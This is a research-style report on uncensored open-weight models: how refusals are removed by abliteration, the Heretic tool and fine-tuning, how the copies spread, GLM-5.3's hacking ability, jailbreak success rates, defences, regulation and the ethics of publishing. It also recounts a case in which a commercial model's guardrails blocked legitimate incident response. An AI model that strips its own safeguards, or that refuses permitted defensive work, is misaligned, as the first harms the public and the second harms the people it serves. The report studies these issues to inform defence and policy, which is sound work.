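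One case involving image models gives a rough idea of how much deleted material gets re-uploaded. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of Civitai's models to Hugging Face by July. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, though more may have gone to sites nobody checked. Removal seems to have made most of the models harder to find.

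Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other large platforms, fewer than the supply-chain account might suggest. As far as they could tell, the rest were only on Hugging Face. Popular models are the most likely to have copies elsewhere, so removals probably work best on models that few people use.

A few accounts make most of the copies, so 10a Labs argues that changes among those accounts would have more effect than changes among producers. That is true of the copies already on Hugging Face. The effect on future supply would be smaller, since the conversion software is free and people could take their requests to another account. Losing the largest redistributor would make new models less convenient to run for a while.

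### The applications built on the copies

To measure demand, 10a Labs searched GitHub and narrowed 44,705 candidate projects to 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. In all, 110 of the applications mentioned Telegram, where people can talk to a model through a bot without installing anything.

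Of the applications, 499, or 30%, used models from the Dolphin family. The study attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose registry offers Dolphin by default, and less to the number of models Hartford has published. Models by huihui-ai were used in 109 applications, but those had 4,264 stars in total, over a third of the stars for the whole collection. Demand therefore looks different when measured by stars instead of by number of applications. The average application had only about seven stars, so many of the 1,643 are probably small personal projects.

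About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140–188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic, so Heretic can't have started it, though it may have added to it later.

10a Labs thinks Ollama was the more important cause, because the growth coincided with improvements to the registry, which many of the applications mention in their documentation. This is plausible, but Ollama's effect is hard to separate from the general growth in AI software, since developers were also building more applications on the ordinary models that Ollama distributes. A count of all GitHub projects that use language models would show whether the uncensored share had grown.

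The study classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, along with content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is broad enough to include offensive but legal material. The collection contained 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators, so even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were other kinds of application. The remaining 75% could have harmless or harmful uses. They include any project that only recommends an uncensored model, whether or not its users run one.

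### How far to trust the figures

No person checked how GPT-5 sorted the Hugging Face repositories, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models GPT-5 missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly included. The headline ratio of copies to originals depends most on how GPT-5 distinguished between the two. If GPT-5 had labelled 5% of the copies as originals instead, the average would have been 2.0 copies per original.

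The search also left out private repositories and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some searches in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These gaps make the totals too low, while classification errors could make them too high or too low.

At least one of the smaller figures looks wrong. The study reports that uncensored models make up 6% of the third-largest redistributor's output, but 364 out of more than 26,000 is about 1.4%. The finding that copying is concentrated in the largest accounts is more reliable, because it comes from counting uploads by account and those accounts upload far more than the rest. The exact number of copies per original is less certain.

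### Why other counts differ

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching for keywords. Several other counts are also in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | Originals that someone had altered to refuse less | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
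| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Language-model repositories that matched a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Models without proper safeguards | 11,598 |
| NPR, May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

Sokhansanj's keywords included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay" and "unlock". A model trained to play characters in a story may still refuse harmful requests, so the list probably included some models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. The count also includes compressed copies. More than half of the repositories used GGUF, the format common on home computers, but the most downloaded models were stored at 16 bits or more. The download figures may undercount popular home versions, because Hugging Face doesn't include downloads from Ollama's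 registry.

Sokhansanj also tested whether the altered models worked as their makers intended. On prompts about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, they complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. But these were selected models, so 74.1% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. 10a Labs repeats the 74.1% figure without mentioning the selection. It also writes that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the models, but Sokhansanj wrote in the abstract that they account for over 60% of the downloads.

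Lin and colleagues traced the links between 17,104 models and their training data. They labelled 1,218 of the models as uncensored and used a neural network to infer the status of the rest.

The count of 11,598 models includes at least one unaltered base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. The team checked a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4% by the team's own definition of "uncensored". An unaltered base model would also pass this check. The count is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many models lack safeguards, but it is probably well above the number from which someone had removed them.

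NPR's comparison with about 600 abliterated models in 2024 shows the largest growth, a tenfold increase in roughly two years. Both numbers depend on the label "abliterated", which many early edited models lacked and which copies usually keep in their names. The increase therefore reflects more copying and wider use of the word as well as more editing. Stokel-Walker's count, from two months later, covers three labels but is only slightly higher, perhaps because it relied on tags that uploaders don't always add.

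### Companies that sell access

Some companies run uncensored models on their own servers and charge for access. One of them, Venice.ai, sells access to 144 models of many kinds and commissioned an uncensored one from Hartford. According to 10a Labs, Hartford made it from a Mistral model using fine-tuning and orthogonalization, and Venice reported that it refused 2.2% of requests. Community accounts, including Triangle104, then published 73 compressed copies. On GitHub, 77 projects use either that model or Venice's paid service. Although a company paid for the model, it now spreads through the same channels as hobbyists' models, and people can run it without dealing with Venice.

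Another company, Abliteration, took its name from the technique. It was founded in Palo Alto in 2025 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported on 2 September 2026 that the company's latest model was an edited version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that Abliteration added a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, in October.

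Abliteration claims that the edit leaves a model's reasoning and coding ability "unchanged". Anthropic's test of an edited GLM-5.3 found no significant loss of capability, which is a weaker claim than "unchanged". Arditi and colleagues' TruthfulQA results are also a reason to check for smaller side effects.

A spokesperson for the service told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company also offers customers a way to set their own rules, and promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". This resembles Hartford's argument that a model without built-in refusals is a better base for adding one's own rules. But a company can enforce such rules only on its own servers.

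A hosted service is also easier for a government to regulate than a file, because it has an owner, an address and paying customers. Gizmodo reported that no federal policy required American developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, July 2026) proposes obligations that would extend along the supply chain to companies that run models for others. Such rules would cover Abliteration and Venice but not people who run models at home. Abliteration also promises to keep no customer data by default, which would make misuse harder to investigate.

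### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face wrote its rules largely to address other problems. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the content policy centres on consent, both to what users see and to how others represent them. Consent is a useful test for a model that imitates a real person, but it is harder to apply to a model that refuses less, because any harm depends on what someone later asks it to do.

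Two other Hugging Face rules come closer to covering uncensored models. One bans content designed for breaking into systems or generating malicious code. The other, recorded in the August 2026 version of ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to minimise the risk of child-abuse or pro-terror material. Removing refusals in general could increase that risk, so a strict reading might cover many uncensored models. Lin and colleagues write as if uploading one already breaks the policy, and note that Hugging Face acts only on user reports. Stokel-Walker is more cautious, since removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that its maker designed it for attacks.

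In October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited GLM-5.3 with the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered a second edited GLM-5.3, whose name was the same but without "for offensive cyber". Users had to accept conditions before downloading that one. The difference in wording doesn't explain why only the first was removed, because the site also still hosted a model from another account that was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not answer questions about its decision.

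According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy also allows the site to "unrank" content instead of deleting it, which would make it less prominent without breaking links for people who use it. The site doesn't appear to do this to uncensored models as a class. In late October 2026, the first page of its trending models included at least three labelled uncensored or abliterated. All three were compressed versions, and two were listed with more than 1.7 million downloads each.

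Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone was a different matter. On that view, taking a model down can be worthwhile even if copies survive, because people who wouldn't look far are less likely to find one. It would do less to stop someone prepared to use Heretic, which can recreate a deleted model from the developer's original weights.

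Heretic's code is hosted on GitHub. The law firm Akerman reports that GitHub allows code with potential for misuse because such code has "educational value" and benefits security work. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms began taking down abliterated models.

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised that the site would remain open and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". The promise mainly addresses the commercial worry that NVIDIA might favour its own chips and partners. But NVIDIA also has a stake in keeping open-weight models available, because people who run their own models need hardware, which it sells.

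NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in July defending open weights, after reports that the US government might ban domestic use of Chinese open models. Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not, according to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026). More than a third of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted came from Chinese models, so a ban could remove them if sites applied it to altered copies. Defending open weights doesn't commit NVIDIA to hosting every altered version, and Hugging Face could still tighten its rules on models sold for attacks.

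## What the spread means for the risk from open-weight models

Uncensored models are now easy to make and hard to withdraw, but how much harm they add depends on what people could already do without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm marginal risk, and compares open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. The same comparison works for methods. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the marginal risk of weight orthogonalization, and later of Heretic, depends on what each added to that.

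The paper divides the assessment into six steps. An analyst names a specific threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Only one of the seven misuse studies the paper reviewed covered every step fully.

Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the two threats they examined themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images that imitate real people. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, so most of the added risk came from ease of use. Once someone shared a model tailored to the purpose, people without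 any skill could produce the pictures.

### What an easier method adds

One view is that weight orthogonalization added very little to the risk. Only one person has to remove a model's refusals, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else. Skilled people were already doing this by fine-tuning in 2023, so a thousand more people learning to do it may not help someone who is looking for an uncensored model.

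That argument depends on how many people would have done the job anyway. Suppose that n people are able to edit a new model, and that each has a probability p of publishing a good uncensored version. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With invented numbers, and assuming that people decide independently, it works out as follows:

| People able to edit the model | Each has a 10% chance of publishing | Each has a 30% chance of publishing |
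|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |

For a popular model that runs on a gaming PC, an easier method of removing refusals hardly changes the outcome. It could matter much more for a model that few people have the equipment or interest to edit. People had put altered versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, although it might seem to be such a model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which also removed the model's refusals, spent about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

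Production rose after Heretic, and new producers appeared faster. This gives some support to the opposing view that ease of editing matters more than researchers expected, because it lets more people make these models and shortens the wait after each release. More producers can cover more models, in more sizes, sooner. But someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to know how its maker edited it, so growth in producers doesn't imply equal growth in users.

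How quickly uncensored copies appear matters most when defenders need time to prepare. If open-weight models reach a dangerous level of ability four months after closed ones, and uncensored copies follow within days, defenders have about four months. If the copies took another two months, defenders would have six. Monthly production totals don't show whether Heretic shortened this delay. That would require measuring the time from each model's release to its first usable uncensored copy, before and after November 2025.

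On present evidence, the first view is probably right about any single popular model. The second is more convincing for large or less popular models, and for people who would rather edit a model privately than download one. Under either view, the model's capabilities limit the harm.

### GLM-5.3 and the ability of the base model

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything, but the same edit that made a small 2024 model willing to discuss hacking has more serious consequences when the model can do the hacking itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards.

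*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's analysis of the model, published on 29 September. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

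On a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. The previous version, GLM-5.2, succeeded on none, and Anthropic interpreted the change as crossing a threshold. Four successes alone are weak evidence for that. If two equally able models had four successes between them, a particular one would have all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also let a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This single demonstration doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but it addresses a weakness of ExploitBench, whose flaws are all public and may have appeared in the training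 data.

Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and doesn't release their weights, so it benefits commercially if people see open models as dangerous. Two government bodies tested the same model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench, as described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The three sets of results look inconsistent until one sees how each tester counted:

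| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | Claude Mythos Preview, 14% | Share of all attempts that produced a complete attack |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best US model, 100% | Partial credit, best of three attempts per task |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 32.6% | Partial credit, one attempt per task |

All three support the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model. They differ on how close it is to the best closed models, partly because CAISI compared it with American models stronger than Mythos Preview. On another CAISI test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%. So "almost as good as Mythos Preview" and "clearly behind the frontier" can both be true.

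The Japanese institute also noted that it tested V8 alone, without the protections that surround it in a real browser, so taking control of V8 doesn't amount to breaking into a computer. Cost limits misuse as well. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most people would have to rent machines to run it.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, with the 100% coming from a version with edited weights. That version refused 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, whereas the original had refused over 90%. Anthropic reported that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models, though some of the attacks require access to a model's weights.

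The original model's refusals may matter less than that last figure suggests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested the officially released version on 13 multistage attack scenarios in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. It may have treated the scenarios as authorised exercises. For this kind of task, though, an attacker would gain little by removing refusals the model wasn't making, but a lot by moving from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

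These results also cast doubt on the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for vulnerability detection in 2024. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically as models improved. Defenders still have better models, but their lead is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The marginal risk needs to be reassessed, both for finding flaws and for building attacks.

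### How much misuse is visible

Most of the public evidence about misuse of uncensored models is anecdotal. NPR found several users on X who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, though it is unclear whether this harmed anyone. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic.

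There is no proof in any of these cases that a model gave correct help or that a crime followed. The forum exchange is still the best evidence that an easy method matters, because the person asking evidently didn't know how to remove the refusals and someone answered with a tool that required no expertise. The people in the other two cases could have downloaded a model with its refusals already removed. The baseline also includes ordinary chatbots, which people have used to plan violence and make abusive images despite their safeguards.

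10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, but a project's description shows what its author intended, not how often anyone used it or what resulted. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a reported case of actual criminal use, in which attackers ran an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over, though the report doesn't establish that anyone had removed the model's refusals.

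Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, told NPR about a different danger. Some abliterated models cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, and Hunter worried about the effect on someone with nobody else to talk to. A model could cause this harm without providing any hard-to-find information. But Hunter was describing demonstrations, which can't show how often such encouragement changes what someone does.

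The number of known misuse cases is a poor measure of the total. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for criminal use and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such logs for a model on a home computer. Misuse of closed models could therefore be documented more often even if open models were misused more. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers this privacy a large part of the danger. He argues that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, so a model that helps with many routine tasks unmonitored could be more useful to criminals than a stronger model under supervision.

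For the same reason, the lack of a confirmed disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Seized computers and court records would be more informative than forum posts, because investigators could check which model a suspect had used, whether its refusals had been removed and whether its answers were right.

### Defenders and other legitimate users

Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter said that police could use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who turned off safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments.

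The most discussed example came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents turned out to come from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the model's guardrails interfered. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to examine more than 17,000 log entries.

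This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defence when time matters. It is weaker evidence about abliteration, because nothing in Forlini's account suggests that Hugging Face had altered GLM-5.2. A model that refused less was enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make the incident less real.

A developer can instead give vetted defenders special access to a closed model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a defender has to join such a programme before an emergency, and small organisations may not qualify. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made a similar argument to justify releasing GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few companies.

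As models become more capable, the benefits and risks of removing their refusals don't necessarily grow together. A novelist or a security analyst may need a model that discusses violence or malware but not one that can build a new attack, and older models already meet that need. A criminal with little skill gains most from a model that can complete the difficult steps alone. The case for removing refusals is therefore stronger for a less capable model than for one like GLM-5.3, although defenders also want the most capable model they can get.

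### Safeguards that might survive editing

Z.ai told reporters that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and editing those weights can undo it. Researchers have therefore looked for protection that is harder to remove.

Abu Shairah and colleagues trained small models to give longer refusals, which mostly survived the removal of one direction. But the knowledge needed to answer the refused questions remains in the weights, so the protection lasts only until someone finds another way to reach that knowledge.

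Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for several kinds of change. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues had a training program repeatedly attack a copy of the model, then adjust the original so that the attack would fail. In simplified form, it searches for weights θ that minimise

average over attacks a of L_harm(a(θ)) + λ · L_general(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after attack a. L_harm is high when the attacked model has regained the unwanted ability, and L_general is high when the unattacked model does badly at ordinary tasks. The number λ sets the weight given to ordinary performance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas Qi and colleagues had needed five steps to weaken Llama 2's refusals.

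A later study led by Xiangyu Qi, who also led that 2023 fine-tuning paper, found that such results could fail after small changes to the test. This is a general problem for the approach, because the training can include only attacks its designers think of, while an attacker can try any number of others and has to succeed only once.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, aimed to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. The team filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as with earlier methods applied after training. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

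Weight orthogonalization can't undo this protection, because removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. Filtering makes misuse harder but can't rule it out. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find it on its own. Training on enough of the missing material would presumably also restore the knowledge.

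Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous viruses. But hacking relies on the same understanding of code that programmers want a model to have, and Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. A filter strong enough to keep a model from learning that skill might also make it worse at fixing software.

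When no safeguard is reliable, a developer can modify a model as an attacker might and test it before release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned models performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be under its threshold for high risk. In biology, they might have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the models. Although this kind of test doesn't make a model safer, the results can give a developer a reason not to release it.

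A worst-case test can underestimate a model's abilities if the testers put too little effort into it. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, less than GLM-5.2. The testers then found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an answer on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings, it scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Had they stopped after the first run, they would have concluded that the newer model was safer. The institute warned that attackers can change the tools and information they give an open-weight model, so a failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

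*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching the amount of testing to marginal risk. It would require the heaviest testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 would fall below that line by CAISI's measure. But a rule based only on ability would miss that the public can't use the strongest closed models without safeguards. The relevant comparison is with what an attacker can obtain. The framework partly addresses this by calling for new evaluations after release, since later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous.

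### What laws and commitments cover

Hacking, fraud and making child sexual abuse material are crimes whether or not someone uses an uncensored model. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Courts can punish users who are caught under such laws, but the laws generally don't settle whether it is legal to remove a model's refusals or publish a tool that does so.

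The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the release itself. It exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. Meta, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, declined to sign it in 2025.

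These duties mostly don't reach the people who edit models. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Kapoor and colleagues report that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours. A third of that is 1.1 million hours, about 500 times what Anthropic used to edit the much newer GLM-5.3. The threshold makes sense for identifying large new training projects, but it doesn't reflect how much an edit that uses little computing power can change a model's behaviour.

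American rules also focus on large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires them to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and doesn't require a model's safeguards to survive editing. The act doesn't cover a hobbyist who runs Heretic at home.

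Z.ai, then known internationally as Zhipu AI, was one of the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no regulator enforces the promise. Z.ai's two-week delay is the kind of caution the commitments were meant to encourage. But Z.ai's safeguards didn't last once other people had the weights, so for an open-weight developer, such a commitment is effective mainly before the model is published.

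## Whether and how to publish such methods

Researchers can hold back a method only until they publish it, much like an open-weight developer with a model's weights. In the "Ethical considerations" section of the April 2024 post, Arditi and colleagues explained their decision and considered whether it was "net good" to publish a new way to jailbreak a model's weights.

### The argument of April 2024

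Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Earlier work had shown that people could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.
2. For every chat model in the study, the developer had also published the base model, which had no safety training to remove.
3. Describing another method, even a simpler and cheaper one, therefore adds no new risk.
4. The result is further evidence that safety training is brittle. It could inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and motivate sturdier training.
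5. Publishing is therefore worthwhile.

The claim about fine-tuning was true, and Qi and colleagues had published strong evidence for it six months earlier. The claim about base models was also true, but it matters less because a base model continues text instead of following instructions, which makes it a poor substitute for a chat model that no longer refuses. The claim also covered only the models in the study, while the method works on many others. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published only the safety-trained versions, so people who wanted fewer refusals had no official base model to use.

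The post's conclusion that disclosure adds no risk also depends on the unstated assumption that anyone who would use the new method would otherwise have used an old one. If some people use the edit because fine-tuning is too much trouble, disclosure lets more people remove refusals, even though removing them was already possible. "Little new risk for these models" would have been easier to defend than "no new risk".

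### What Nanda and Arditi said later

Neel Nanda reconsidered the decision to publish in the same comment where he admitted underestimating the demand for the edit. By then, three abliterated models had more than 100,000 downloads each. The team had discussed whether to publish at the time, and Nanda had thought it was clearly fine, because anyone who cared could already fine-tune, and one person doing so could supply everyone else.

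Nanda still believes that jailbroken open models would have been available anyway and that the paper made no big difference. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He wrote that it probably did, but he didn't know whether this awareness had led to any change. He guesses that all these effects are small compared with the paper's effect on research. It had over 400 citations, more than any other paper he had supervised in the mentoring program. For a while, newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, often told him the paper had drawn them to the field.

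Nanda was judging his own project, so the favourable parts of his assessment should be read with caution. His admission about demand is more credible because it counts against his original argument. Eric Hartford was publishing uncensored fine-tunes in 2023, which is good independent support for Nanda's view that altered models would have existed anyway. It doesn't show how many there would have been, or how soon after each release they would have appeared.

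Andy Arditi told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The article presents his comment as part of a wider disagreement over whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models, so readers shouldn't take it as regret about the paper. A researcher could consistently defend publishing the method and still want a website to refuse some of the models people make with it.

### Whether the promised benefits arrived

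The researchers hoped for better-informed decisions about releasing models. In late April 2026, two years after the post, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, according to NPR. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", although people can download it openly from Hugging Face and GitHub. The lawmakers were impressed by how easy the finished models were to get, so the hobbyists' work probably did more to raise lawmakers' awareness than the researchers' measurements.

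There is little sign that this changed the rules. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, reports that the US government introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026 under which major developers check new models for safety before release. The framework doesn't cover open-source models, whose safeguards the 2024 result had shown to be brittle.

The hope for sturdier training has gone better. In September 2026, Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University introduced Decoy Direction Optimization, a defence that edits the weights of a finished model. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, gives these results:

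| Attack | Success before the defence | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard removal of the refusal direction, on Llama 3 | 85% | 1.8% |
| Heretic | 88.7% | 18% |

The standard attack's success rate stayed below 10% in all six model families tested. The defence also took 30 to 450 times less computation to set up than defences that require training. This is progress on the problem the 2024 post identified, and it grew directly out of that work. But Heretic, the tool people are most likely to use, still succeeded about a fifth as often as before. A defence aimed at the refusal direction also gives no obvious protection against fine-tuning, which doesn't need to find that direction.

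Voss's article itself drops a qualifier. The 85% in its headline matches the attack's success rate on Llama 3 before the defence, but the relative reductions in the table are about 98% and 80%. According to a second headline on the page, the defence cuts abliteration "to Under 10%", which leaves out the result for Heretic.

### Whether someone else would have found it

Withholding the method would have achieved little if others would soon have found it, and several people were close. Nina Rimsky had already published a forum post about steering a model past its refusals, though the steering damaged the text too much to be useful. Andy Zou's demo and Theia Vogel's library already let people experiment with directions in a running model. Arditi said in the comments that going from removing a direction at run time to removing it from the weights was not a big step.

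On this evidence, not publishing would probably have delayed the weight edit by months rather than years. Such a delay can be valuable when someone uses it to prepare a defence, but nobody was preparing one for this method in April 2024.

Rediscovery would also have had a drawback, because a hobbyist who found the edit by trial and error would have had no reason to test thirteen models or to warn that the direction might represent something other than refusal. By publishing first, the researchers at least gave later users a list of limits and gave later researchers definite claims to test. FailSpy and *Projected Abliteration* passed on some of those limits.

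### Weidmann's case for open access

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, defends publication on different grounds. He told NPR that AI models process and retrieve information, much like search engines. He calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine".

If a new method gave many more people access to uncensored models, that would weaken Arditi and colleagues' defence, which depends on disclosure making little difference. It would strengthen Weidmann's, because he wants wider access. Statistics on the growth of abliterated models therefore can't settle the disagreement. The underlying question is who should decide what a model will do, and how dangerous the model has to be before the answer changes.

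The comparison with a search engine suits a model that answers questions, but it suits GLM-5.3 much less well, because a criminal using a search engine still has to write the attack, while GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on known browser flaws.

Weidmann's worry that only the powerful will have unrestricted models is more persuasive, because a company that trains a model can run it internally without the safeguards it imposes on customers. But removing refusals reduces developers' control only over models that are already open. That is a gain, but it doesn't end the imbalance he describes, because the weights of the strongest models remain private.

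A reader of the 2024 post took a third position. If a model could substantially help someone design a biological weapon, the reader argued, its developer should not train it, or should destroy it on finding out, rather than release it with safeguards that someone might break. On that view, publishing a way to remove refusals does no great harm as long as developers don't release models for which refusals are the last safeguard. The weakness of this position is that the researchers who decide whether to publish a method don't decide which models are released.

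### Full release, and what withholding code achieves

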